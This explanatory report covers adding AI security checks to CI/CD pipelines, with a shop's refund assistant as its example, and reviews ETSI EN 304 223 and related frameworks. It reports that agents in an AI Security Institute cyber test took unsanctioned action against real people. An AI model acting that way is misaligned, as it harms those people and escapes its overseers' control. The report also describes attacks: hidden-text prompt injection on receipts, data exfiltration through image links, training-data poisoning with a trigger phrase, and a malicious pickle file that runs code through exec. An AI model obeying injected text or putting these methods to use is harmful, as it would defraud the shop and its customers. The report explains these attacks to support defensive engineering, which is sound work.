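# Building AI security checks into product design and CI/CD pipelines before regulation requires them

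## Software delivery pipelines and what an AI model changes in them

Software teams commonly use a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, an automated sequence that builds, tests and releases their product each time someone changes it. Many of these products now contain an AI model, often rented from another company, and can fail in ways that the older checks do not catch. Voluntary codes, including the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, describe how to look for such failures from design through live operation. Binding law is arriving more slowly, and the European Union has postponed some of its requirements for AI systems, so for many products the engineering team decides how much of this work to do and how early to start.

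### One change, from commit to rollback

For example, an online shop might want to extend its refund period from 14 days to 30. A programmer edits the code and its test, tries both on her own machine, and commits the change, adding it to the shared record of the product's source code. *Continuous Integration* (2024), a guide on the software author Martin Fowler's site, describes what happens next. A server detects the commit, fetches the product's full source code, builds a working copy and runs a first set of automated tests. The usual target for this step is ten minutes, because programmers are waiting for the result. Slower tests, some of them against a real database, then run on other machines and may take a couple of hours. The team also tries the build in staging, a copy of the live system that uses the same versions of the operating system and database software, because any difference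 between the two systems could hide a fault.

In a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* explains at length, the team sends a small share of real traffic to the new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two. If a defect makes 20% of requests to the new version fail, and that version receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. Monitoring of error counts and response times detects the difference between the versions, and the pipeline then rolls back by returning all traffic to the old version.

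In *The Deployment Pipeline*, an early account from the consultancy ThoughtWorks, Farley (2007) described the pipeline as a sequence of gates, or checks that a change must pass before it moves to the next stage. The check-in gate compiled the code and ran quick tests. The acceptance gate tested the product end to end against the business's requirements, and the deployment system would not install a version that had failed there. Engineers call a passing test green and a failing one red. *Continuous Integration* states that "99.9% green is still red", meaning that one failing test is enough to fail the whole run.

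Teams automate gates partly because people forget steps and manual releases are slow. Farley recalled somebody losing two hours before discovering that one environment kept its template files in a different place. He also reported that automated releases took seconds or minutes, while manual ones had taken days, often at weekends. Human reviewers also can't keep up with the volume of changes at a large company. By 2018, an internal service at Google was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes to live systems every day. These changes need checking because Google traces a majority of its own incidents to new code or new configuration. Some teams remove the last human approval as well. Under continuous deployment, as O'Reilly's *Continuous Deployment* defines it, every commit that passes all the gates goes live, so a weak gate lets mistakes reach customers.

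An artefact is anything a pipeline stores or ships, such as code, a dataset, a prompt, a model file or a test report. Its provenance is the record of where it came from and who changed it. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, recommends generating as much provenance data as possible at every stage. Farley's teams took a simpler, related precaution. They built each version once and carried that same build through every gate so that they shipped what they had tested, which is hard to guarantee with a rented model.

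### The same shop adds a model

The shop now gives its customers an assistant that answers questions about refunds. The assistant uses a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which the shop rents from a supplier and calls over the internet. The refund period in the code is still 30 days and its test still passes, but the assistant may still give a customer a different answer. Its answer depends on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and on the training data. It also depends on the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the shop sends with each question, on the documents that the assistant retrieves, which may include an old refund policy that nobody deleted, and on the tools it can use, such as a search of the order database.

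A pipeline that runs only when someone commits code will miss a colleague's edit to a policy page that the model retrieves. For teams that train their own models, the model itself can also change. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how machine-learning teams add continuous training to CI/CD, so that fresh data can produce a new model without a programmer changing the product. Prompts, datasets and retrieved documents therefore need their own version records and tests.

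Adding a language model also makes a pipeline's results less repeatable. Google expects a build from last week's inputs to give the same output this week, but a language model's answers vary, partly by design. The model gives every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a raw score z, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all of the probability. At zero, the software always picks that token, so identical questions should get identical answers.

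An AI model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so a sensible test would accept either, but a test that requires an exact text match would fail one of them.

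The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, adding 10^20 to 0.1 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. On a model server, the order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together, which is effectively random to any one customer. The engineers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The fix made the model slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of the fix. A firm that runs its own model can choose to accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model is limited to what the supplier offers.

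None of this fits a rule that one failed test stops a release. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) built a gate for an in-house marketing assistant that uses thresholds instead. A new version has to complete at least 80% of its test tasks properly and pass at least 95% of its safety tests. It also has to meet thresholds for speed, keeping track of a long conversation and citing sources. A version that meets every threshold goes forward, one that narrowly misses waits for human review, and one that falls far short goes back. Maiorano set the thresholds from experience with that one product, so another team would have to find its own.

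### Changes that nobody on the team made

A team that uses somebody else's code library can name an exact version and keep getting it, as *Continuous Integration* recommends. A team that rents a model can also name a version, but the provider may serve a different one under that name. On 8 October 2026 Google began to redirect requests for its model gemini-3.7-flash to the newer gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found the redirect in Google's public change log but no sign of it in the model's responses. A shop that had tested 3.7 was running 3.8 from that day, without a commit, a build or a gate.

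Suppliers do publish notice periods for such changes. Facchini compared those of five model developers and one hosting company and found anything from no stated period to six months, in documentation that the supplier can edit at will. In both cases where the promise could be set against what happened, customers got three months instead of six. (The study covers public terms only; a large customer may have negotiated better ones.)

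A model's behaviour can also change when its weights do not. A supplier can alter its hidden instructions to the model, its content filters, the documents or tools the model draws on, or the routing that decides which of several models answers a request. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine suppliers disclose about all this. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, and most published safety test results, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the version answering customers was the version in the safety documents. Customers who want to rule out secret model swaps therefore have to test for them, though the findings do not show that suppliers make such swaps.

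*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested for changes in 189 endpoints, each an address at which a company serves a model, every hour for more than four months. The requests were cheap because each sent only the letter "x" and asked for one token back. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so the researchers used a statistical test to identify lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, but the method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new chips or new server software. It also requires a supplier that discloses the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace did.

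A change may improve a model, but the earlier studies that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reviews found that silent updates frequently made existing prompts work worse. They also found that a newer model could do worse on particular tasks while its average score rose, so the supplier's average is of little use to a shop that cares about refund questions. Facchini describes an audit result as a dated claim about something the provider controls, and the same is true of a passing test on a rented model.

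### Threats, and the line between security and safety

An attacker can try to reach most of the things that shape an assistant's answers. Some attacks happen before the product goes live. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data so that the model misbehaves later. For example, a fraudster files hundreds of fake support tickets, the shop trains a model on them, and the model learns to approve any refund request that contains a certain odd phrase. A malicious model file looks like an ordinary download but contains harmful code or altered weights. For example, a developer downloads a free model from a public site, and when the file loads, a program inside it copies the firm's passwords.

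Other attacks target the running system. Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. For example, a customer uploads a receipt with a line of white text on a white background telling the assistant to approve the refund, and the assistant approves it. Training data leakage occurs when a model reproduces private material from its training data, such as when a stranger asks the assistant to complete a half-written letter and the reply contains a real customer's address. Weight theft means copying the model itself. An intruder might download the file containing the shop's trained model, and a competitor could then run it without having paid for the training.

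Excessive permissions make the other problems worse, especially for agents, which are models that act through tools as well as answer questions. The shop's assistant only needed to look up orders, but somebody also gave it permission to issue refunds, so one bad answer can cost the shop money. Hidden text on a receipt would do little harm if the assistant could only answer questions.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* matches such threats to controls. It lists digital signatures and hashes (short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed) for poisoned data, and encryption and access limits for model theft. Much of this is long-established computer security applied to new kinds of file. The catalogue explains why each control should help but does not measure how much it does. The pipeline also needs protection. Chandramouli and colleagues point to the Solorigate attack, in which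 intruders compromised a single supplier and reached several government agencies through software that those agencies trusted.

Security means protecting against attackers, while safety means avoiding harm whether or not anyone attacks. If the assistant reads an outdated policy page and tells a customer that her time has run out, she loses her money even though no attacker was involved. Chandramouli and colleagues make a similar distinction between attacks and the defects that legitimate developers introduce through carelessness, and they want supply-chain security to track both. The two distinctions do not quite match, because a careless defect is often what an attacker later exploits.

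Some checks protect against both attacks and ordinary errors. A cap of 50 euros on any refund the assistant can issue limits the loss whether the cause is a fraudster's hidden text or a plain error, and rollback works whatever caused the fault. The safety score in Maiorano's gate combines resistance to prompt injection and the filtering of harmful requests in one figure. That is convenient for a release decision, but a team would have to open the individual test records to see whether one had improved while the other got worse. Other checks cover only one kind of problem. A valid signature on a model file is good evidence that nobody has tampered with it, but doesn't show that the model gives sound advice.

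### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about whether such checks work comes in eight kinds, and they differ a good deal in what they can show.

- Documents, such as standards and company policies, show what somebody recommended or promised.
- A calculation shows what follows if its assumptions hold.
- An experiment can show that a check made a difference, under the conditions of the test.
- Observation of live services or public code shows what happens in practice, though seldom why.
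- An incident report shows that a failure is possible and how one case unfolded, without showing how common it is.
- A survey shows what people say they do.
- An audit shows how far a system or a firm met a set of criteria on a particular date.
- A comparison with another industry shows what voluntary rules achieved there, which carries over only as far as the two industries are alike.

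## What the voluntary codes ask of engineering teams

ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is closer to a checklist than the other codes a product team could adopt. It is 16 pages long and free to download, and it covers both the shop that rents a refund assistant and the company that trained the model. Its publisher, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as makers of European standards. Most of the wording comes from a code that the UK government published earlier in 2025.

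### From British guidance to a European standard

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidelines on building AI systems securely. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January, builds on them. It is more formal, with numbered provisions, and adds a phase for the end of a system's life.

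The officials had consulted on the plan between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. NCSC's slide deck, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, reports 123 responses, with 11% opposed and 9% undecided. Respondents chose to take part and were judging a proposal that nobody had yet tried. Their answers suggest that practitioners found the principles reasonable, but they don't show that the principles prevent attacks.

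When DSIT (2025), the UK's technology department, published the Code, it announced that it would submit the text to ETSI's committee on securing AI and later update it to mirror the resulting standard. ETSI published its first version, a technical specification called TS 104 223, in April 2025. The government also wrote an implementation guide, which was to become the basis of a companion report, TR 104 128, according to Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*. The guide may help a firm like the shop more than the standard does, because it works through particular cases. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) describes one of these cases, an organisation that uses a public language model through an outside supplier's API.

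A technical specification needs approval only from ETSI's own committee. A European Standard (the "EN" in the name) also goes to national standards bodies for comment and a vote. For this document, that process began on 8 September 2025 and ended on 8 December, the day ETSI adopted the standard. The national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Estonia's edition became valid on 31 December 2025. Its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. Becoming a European Standard therefore did not by itself give the document a role under EU law.

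The text changed little between the UK Code and ETSI's version. ETSI widened the definition of a System Operator to include whoever maintains a system, and added notes on how the roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act. The editing was otherwise so light that the entry for End-users still says the group exists because of "the voluntary Code", and a cross-reference to provisions on open-source models leads to a clause that contains none. Wired-Gov, a British government news site, reported in January 2026 that the UK Code would soon change to match ETSI's version. The provisions are nearly identical, so a British firm loses little by working from either.

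### A shop with three roles

The standard gives most of the work to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy or maintain one, and Data Custodians control permission to use the data and look after its integrity. Two other groups, End-users and Affected Entities (people or technologies that the system affects only indirectly), mostly receive information and support.

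The supplier of the shop's language model is a Developer. The shop is probably one too, since the definition covers anyone who creates or adapts a model "and/or system", and the shop built a system from a rented model, a prompt and its own policy pages. The shop is also a System Operator because it runs the assistant, and a Data Custodian because it decides which documents and orders the assistant can read. ETSI allows one firm to hold several roles, so most of the list can apply even to a shop with no machine-learning staff.

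A shop that switched on a supplier's ready-made refund bot would have less to do. The UK government says an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is likely to be a System Operator and would follow only the relevant parts of the Code. Neither text specifies how much prompt-writing counts as adapting a system rather than using it. This matters because some provisions, including the one on logging changes to prompts, name only Developers.

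### From design to disposal

The 13 principles span five phases, and ETSI divides them into 72 provisions, counting sub-provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gave the same total for the April specification. Design and development account for 57 of the 72, so most of the work comes before any customer uses the product.

The four design principles cover staff training, designing for security as well as performance, managing threats, and human responsibility. At the shop, somebody would write down which problem the assistant should solve and what could go wrong before anyone built it. The team would vet the model supplier and look for functions the product does not need. If the rented model accepts audio but customers only type, the audio input gives attackers an extra way in, and the shop has to manage that risk. If the shop relies on people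 to catch bad refunds, it has to support them with technical measures, such as a queue that holds large refunds until an employee approves them.

The five development principles cover asset tracking, infrastructure security, supply chain security, documentation and testing. If the shop trains a model on private customer messages, it keeps those messages in the training and development environments and out of the live system. It publishes a policy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and it writes and tests a plan for AI incidents. If it chooses a poorly documented model, perhaps because no other supplier sells one that handles Estonian, it records the reason and shares the record with its users.

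Deployment has one principle, on communication. The shop tells customers where their messages go, whether employees read them or a supplier trains on them, and what the assistant tends to get wrong. The two maintenance principles cover updates and monitoring. The last principle covers securely deleting data and configuration details when the shop retires the assistant or hands its model to another company.

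The standard is about security, so a customer losing her refund because of an outdated policy page is only at the edge of its scope. The closest provisions require a system to withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure" and recommend reading logs to check that a model still produces the desired outputs. A team that wanted to catch wrong answers that no attack caused would have to add its own tests.

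### "Shall" in a standard that nobody has to adopt

Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The UK Code has a table that defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", which sounds contradictory until one asks who is making a promise. A firm that ignores EN 304 223 owes ETSI nothing. A firm that claims to conform has to meet every "shall" that applies to its role, and a customer who has written conformity into a contract can hold the firm to it. (ETSI's drafting rules ban "must" altogether, except in quotations.)

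The standard is also likely to reach firms that never chose it through purchasing. Under the standard, a team that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. If a bank adopts EN 304 223, its software suppliers can expect questions about it.

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". All six provisions on the supply chain have a "shall", compared with two of the six on testing, one of the five on human responsibility and one of the four on monitoring. The monitoring provision requires firms to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, so a firm could claim to conform without reading any of its logs.

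The table below shows where ten provisions fit in a pipeline. ETSI does not mention CI/CD and rarely specifies what form a record should take, so the last three columns are an interpretation of what an engineering team would do.

| Provision | What it covers | Strength | Pipeline stage | Record | Can a team automate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Analysing threats and managing risks | Shall; "should" for regular reviews and AI-specific attacks | Design, and again when a setting changes | Dated threat model | Only the reminders |
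| 5.1.2-6 | Giving the system no more permissions than it needs | Shall | Design and configuration | List of permissions, with a reason and risk assessment for each | Mostly: a script can compare the list with the live settings |
| 5.2.1-1 | Keeping an inventory of assets and their connections | Shall | Build | Inventory, such as an AI bill of materials | Mostly |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-running evaluations on released models that the team intends to use | Shall | Choice of model | Scores, with model version and date | Yes, once the tests exist |
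| 5.2.4-1.2 | Releasing cryptographic hashes for model components that others receive | Shall | Build and publication | A hash for each component | Yes |
| 5.2.4-3 | Logging changes to prompts and model configuration | **Should only** | Commit | History of who changed what, and when | Yes |
| 5.2.5-1 | Security testing before release | Shall | Gate before release | Test report for that build | Partly |
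| 5.2.5-2.1 | Using independent security testers | **Should only** | Staging | Outside tester's report | No |
| 5.4.1-2 | Treating a major update as a new version and testing it again | **Should only** | Return to the gate before release | New test report | Mostly, once somebody defines "major" |
| 5.4.2-1 | Logging system and user actions | Shall | Live operation | Logs | Yes |

The easiest entries to automate are those that record facts the pipeline already has. For example, a team that stores its prompts beside its code meets most of 5.2.4-3 without extra work. Threat modelling is the hardest to automate. A pipeline can block a new permission until somebody updates the threat model, but it cannot check whether the update was thoughtful. Testing before release falls in between, because a machine can replay known attacks every night, but people or other models still have to invent new ones.

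Some of the recommendations are firmer than they look because another provision covers nearly the same ground. Logging prompt changes is only a "should" under 5.2.4-3, but under 5.1.2-3 Developers shall create an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts", which would be hard to do without recording when the prompts changed. Similarly, retesting after major updates is a recommendation under 5.4.1-2, but under 5.2.5-1 Developers shall ensure that all the models and systems they release have gone through security testing. That requirement covers major updates if they count as releases, as a cautious team would assume, though a team in a hurry could argue that they don't.

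### Rented models and missing pass marks

The provisions fit rented models less well than models a firm holds itself. A hash, for example, is useful only to someone who has the model file, and a firm that rents a model never receives that file.

The standard requires System Operators to tell End-users before they update a model. It also requires Developers to notify System Operators of security updates, but for other model changes it only recommends that they help, for instance with preview access or with versioned interfaces that let a customer stay on a known version. When Google redirected one model name to a newer model in October 2026, the affected customers were the System Operators who are supposed to give advance warning. An operator in that position can warn its users only if it receives notice or checks the supplier's change log. It would do better to negotiate notice in its contract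 than to rely on the standard.

The standard also contains no numerical pass marks. It requires the shop to test its assistant but doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed. A shop that uploads 20 receipts with hidden instructions and one that uploads 20,000 can both report that they tested before release. Other provisions call for "appropriate" measures or "proportionate" protections, and System Operators may weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk.

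There are decent reasons for ETSI not to set a maximum failure rate. A rate that is tolerable in an assistant that looks up orders would be reckless in one that pays out money, and any number ETSI printed in 2025 might be outdated a year later. ETSI also concedes that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after a firm has applied its controls. But without a set limit, customers learn less from a claim of conformity. Readers could examine and challenge the published thresholds in Maiorano's gate more easily than a statement that somebody had tested the product.

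ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on conformance assessment (how to check that a system meets the provisions). EN 304 223 refers to it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems. According to Wired-Gov, it was still in development in January 2026, so the first adopters had requirements but no agreed ETSI method for checking them. ETSI's equivalent for internet-connected household devices contains test scenarios for assessors to work through. A similar document for AI would make two assessments of the same assistant easier to compare, though it could still let the firm set the acceptable failure rate.

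A further report, TR 104 159, would apply the principles to generative AI. In its announcement of the standard, ETSI (2026) listed deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright among the report's subjects, and promised more prescriptive specifications "where necessary".

### What the other frameworks are for

A large customer's security questionnaire may name several other documents, and a small team has no need to adopt them all.

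NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the broadest of these codes. NIST published version 1.0, which ETSI cites, in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework helps an organisation decide which risks matter and who is responsible for them, under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. It covers fairness, privacy and reliability as well as security. A shop using it would ask whether the assistant turns down more refunds from customers who write in clumsy English, which EN 304 223 does not cover. However, the framework lists outcomes to aim for and gives engineers few specific tasks.

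NIST's SP 800-218A, from July 2024, is closer to daily engineering work. It extends version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general list of practices for writing secure software, to generative AI and large general-purpose models. One added practice is checking the integrity of training and testing data before using it. The document is meant for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and buyers. A team that already follows the framework will probably find it an easier starting point than ETSI's standard, since it adds to a list the team knows. NIST issued a draft of version 1.2 of the framework in December 2025, so a supplier should ask which version a customer means.

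ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which a firm governs its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify the firm against it, which appeals to sales departments. The certificate covers the management system, so a shop could hold one while its assistant still obeyed instructions hidden in white text on a receipt, provided the shop had a working process for finding and correcting such faults.

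The lists from OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, are the most useful of these documents for writing tests. Its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications starts with prompt injection and includes "excessive agency", its term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. OWASP issued a separate list for agents in December 2025. Its AI Exchange, a longer catalogue of threats and controls, is a reference for ten of the 13 principles in EN 304 223. A team cannot conform to a list of risks, and a product that passes one test for each entry may still fall to a slightly different attack.

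These documents can be used together with little conflict. A firm could use EN 304 223 as its list of duties, draw its test attacks from OWASP, and leave ISO certification until a customer asks for it. EN 304 223 cites neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SP 800-218A, and it labels all the documents it does cite as optional, so a firm can conform to it without reading any of them.

### Codes for frontier laboratories

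EN 304 223 also applies to the laboratories that train the most capable models, but it deals mostly with attackers who poison, trick or steal models. During 2026, government bodies turned to incidents that the model itself causes while its developer is still training or testing it.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) announced in July that a ten-member network of public institutes had completed its first guidance document on evaluation. Members include the UK, the US, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The British member is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

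On 12 October 2026, three weeks after the Prime Minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper sets out the practices and controls that the Institute considers most urgent for frontier AI laboratories. The Institute argued that AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging during development, before release. As it reported on its blog, it had encountered the problem itself when agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

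The Institute wants to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and does not seek to impose requirements. EN 304 223 took roughly this route in just over two years, from the guidelines of November 2023 to adoption in December 2025. At the same pace, a formal standard based on the October statement would arrive near the end of 2028.

Until then the arrangement depends on goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report of 18 November, praised the Institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. According to the report, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

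American agencies published their own document in the same month as the Institute's statement. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence" agents, the agencies' term for the advanced systems they have in mind. (The NSA is the National Security Agency.) The main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies add that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The ten headings fall into five stages:

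- **Prepare:** technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff.
- **Detect:** monitoring for unexpected activity; validating and securing the monitors.
- **Respond:** collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; mitigating and shutting down undesired activity.
- **Recover:** verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work.
- **Report:** coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; sharing information publicly.

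These practices address agents very different from the shop's refund assistant, although several of their headings are similar to those in EN 304 223. The practices and the standard differ most on reporting. ETSI's standard covers helping users during an incident and receiving vulnerability reports, but it has no provisions on notifying a government.

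## The checks at each stage, from design to monitoring

EN 304 223 requires a team to limit what its AI system can do and to test it before release, but lets the team decide how. Suppose the shop's refund assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day. It runs on a rented language model, reads the shop's policy pages and order database, and can issue refunds. Customers upload photos of their receipts, which are read by a second model, a small open one that the shop downloaded and runs on its own server.

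### Design: deciding what the assistant may do

A web form could handle most refunds without a language model. In the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos advises chatbot builders to consider a simpler, task-specific algorithm first, because a language model adds complexity and risk. The shop decides it needs a language model for customers who have lost their order number or can't explain their problem in a form.

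The team then writes a threat model, an analysis of who might attack the assistant, how, and what would stop them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) works through one for a furniture retailer whose chatbot answers questions and files returns. The retailer's own documents carry little risk, because employees wrote them and the company could probably trace whoever planted an instruction there. Customers' messages are more dangerous. A customer might try to return somebody else's order. An attacker might persuade a customer to paste in a prompt that makes the chatbot look up her data and add it to the web address of an image. When her browser fetches the image, the data goes to the attacker's server.

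The shop can't copy this threat model unchanged, because it also accepts receipts, which anyone can make. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every system the assistant can reach, with its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm the assistant could do with them, including by using them in the wrong order. For example, the assistant could change a customer's bank details and then issue a refund to the new account, even though permission to change the details might look harmless by itself.

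OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, depending on whether it only reads data, whether its actions are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Looking up an order would rate low and issuing a refund high. The shop therefore puts the refund rules in ordinary code outside the model. The model can request a refund, but before paying, the refund function will:

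- confirm that the customer has logged in and that the order is hers;
- take the price and date from the order database, whatever the conversation or the receipt says;
- refuse if more than 30 days have passed, or if total refunds would exceed the price she paid;
- pay up to 50 euros at once, and send anything larger to an employee for approval;
- send every refund to an employee once the day's automatic payments reach 5,000 euros.

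The last rule is needed because a cap on single refunds does not limit their number. Without this rule, a fraudster with many accounts could collect 200 refunds of 49 euros, or 9,800 euros in total, and never trigger a review.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* makes the case for putting the rules outside the model. A "confused deputy" is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix the classic version of this flaw, but the article calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises teams to reduce the risk and the damage because they cannot expect a complete fix. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that NCSC also wants a model to have no more privileges than the person it is dealing with. So while the assistant serves one customer, the database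 should return only her orders.

Human approval works only if the right person gives it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends that end users confirm every operation of certain outside tools, even when the tool only reads data. This protects users when a stranger has tricked the assistant. But at the shop, the user may be the fraudster and would confirm the refund, so an employee has to decide. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that even a vigilant reviewer may overlook a stealthy attack, and that frequent requests for confirmation are a burden. The shop's approval screen should show the employee the order record and the original receipt, because hidden text that misled the assistant could also distort its summary.

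### Data: controlling what the assistant reads

If the old 14-day policy is still in the folder the assistant searches, the assistant may quote it. The shop therefore keeps a source record for each page, listing its owner, origin, approval date, next review date, and hash.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one comma produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. The pipeline computes each page's hash and compares it with the approved value. If they differ, the assistant can't use the page until its owner approves the new text. This check fails if an attacker can edit both the page and the list of approved hashes, so the people who edit pages should not be able to change the list. It also can't detect an outdated page. The old refund policy still matches its own hash, so only the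 review date will prompt somebody to remove it.

Deleting a page from the website may not remove its text from the assistant's search index. Search software for language models usually keeps its own copy of the text, split into passages, each stored with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The pipeline should rebuild this index from the approved pages so that no deleted passage remains. Sotiropoulos recommends logging the search terms and the identity of each retrieved document, and keeping dated snapshots of smaller collections. With those records, the shop can find out which documents the assistant had retrieved when it told a customer that her time had run out.

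Sanitisation removes material that the assistant doesn't need. One script can strip hidden text, comments and unexpected links from policy pages. Another can remove names and card numbers from old support tickets that the shop wants to use as test cases. Neither script will detect every harmful sentence, because an instruction in plain visible English looks much like any other text.

Receipts allow a stricter method. The shop has its receipt reader return only an order number, a date and a total, each in a fixed format, so no field can carry an instruction hidden in white text. At worst, the instruction can corrupt one of the three values, and the refund function takes the price and date from the database anyway. OpenAI's safety page recommends structured outputs like these but adds that they do not fully remove the risk. Structured outputs also discard useful information, such as a shop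 assistant's handwritten note that the item was already damaged.

### Outside models: how loading a file can run code

A downloaded model might seem to be only a large table of numbers, but several common formats can hold instructions too. Many models, including those saved with the popular PyTorch library, have used Python's pickle format, which stores the steps for rebuilding an object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, from the company that runs the largest public site for sharing models, explains how an attacker can exploit this:

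1. The program opens the file and follows its instructions in order.
2. An instruction called GLOBAL imports a Python function by name. In an honest file, this might be a function that rebuilds a table of weights.
3. In a malicious file, the instruction imports `exec`, a standard function that runs any text it receives as Python code.
4. The file then supplies the attacker's code as a piece of text.
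5. An instruction called REDUCE calls the function with that text, and the code runs with all the permissions of the program that opened the file.

The file can then load its real contents, so the user notices nothing. Testing the model's answers comes too late, because the attack has finished before the model produces any output.

Safetensors, a newer format, has no instruction for calling a function. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that a file consists of a header of up to 100 megabytes that describes the tables of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format is now the default on the company's site. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that files also loaded around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor.

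Teams that still need pickle files can restrict which functions a file may import. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default called only functions on an approved list, as mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum. A programmer can turn this protection off by writing `weights_only=False`, and may be tempted to when a file fails to load. The shop's pipeline can search every change for that phrase and require a second engineer to approve any change that contains it.

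A scanner adds protection by reading a pickle file's instructions without running them. Many scanners look for imports on a list of known dangerous functions, so they miss dangerous imports that are not on the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security firm uploaded a malicious file to a test page on Hugging Face and the site's scanners did not flag it. The firm's own scanner instead permits a short list of safe imports and blocks everything else. To compile the list, the engineers inspected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular models and found that most files used the same few imports.

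A scanner that blocks everything unfamiliar will reject some safe files. In the firm's own test, it wrongly flagged about 1% of them, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside a model file is not always malicious. An engineer who is sure a file is safe can add its import to the permitted list. Every later file with that import will then pass too, so the shop should review additions to the list as carefully as changes to its code.

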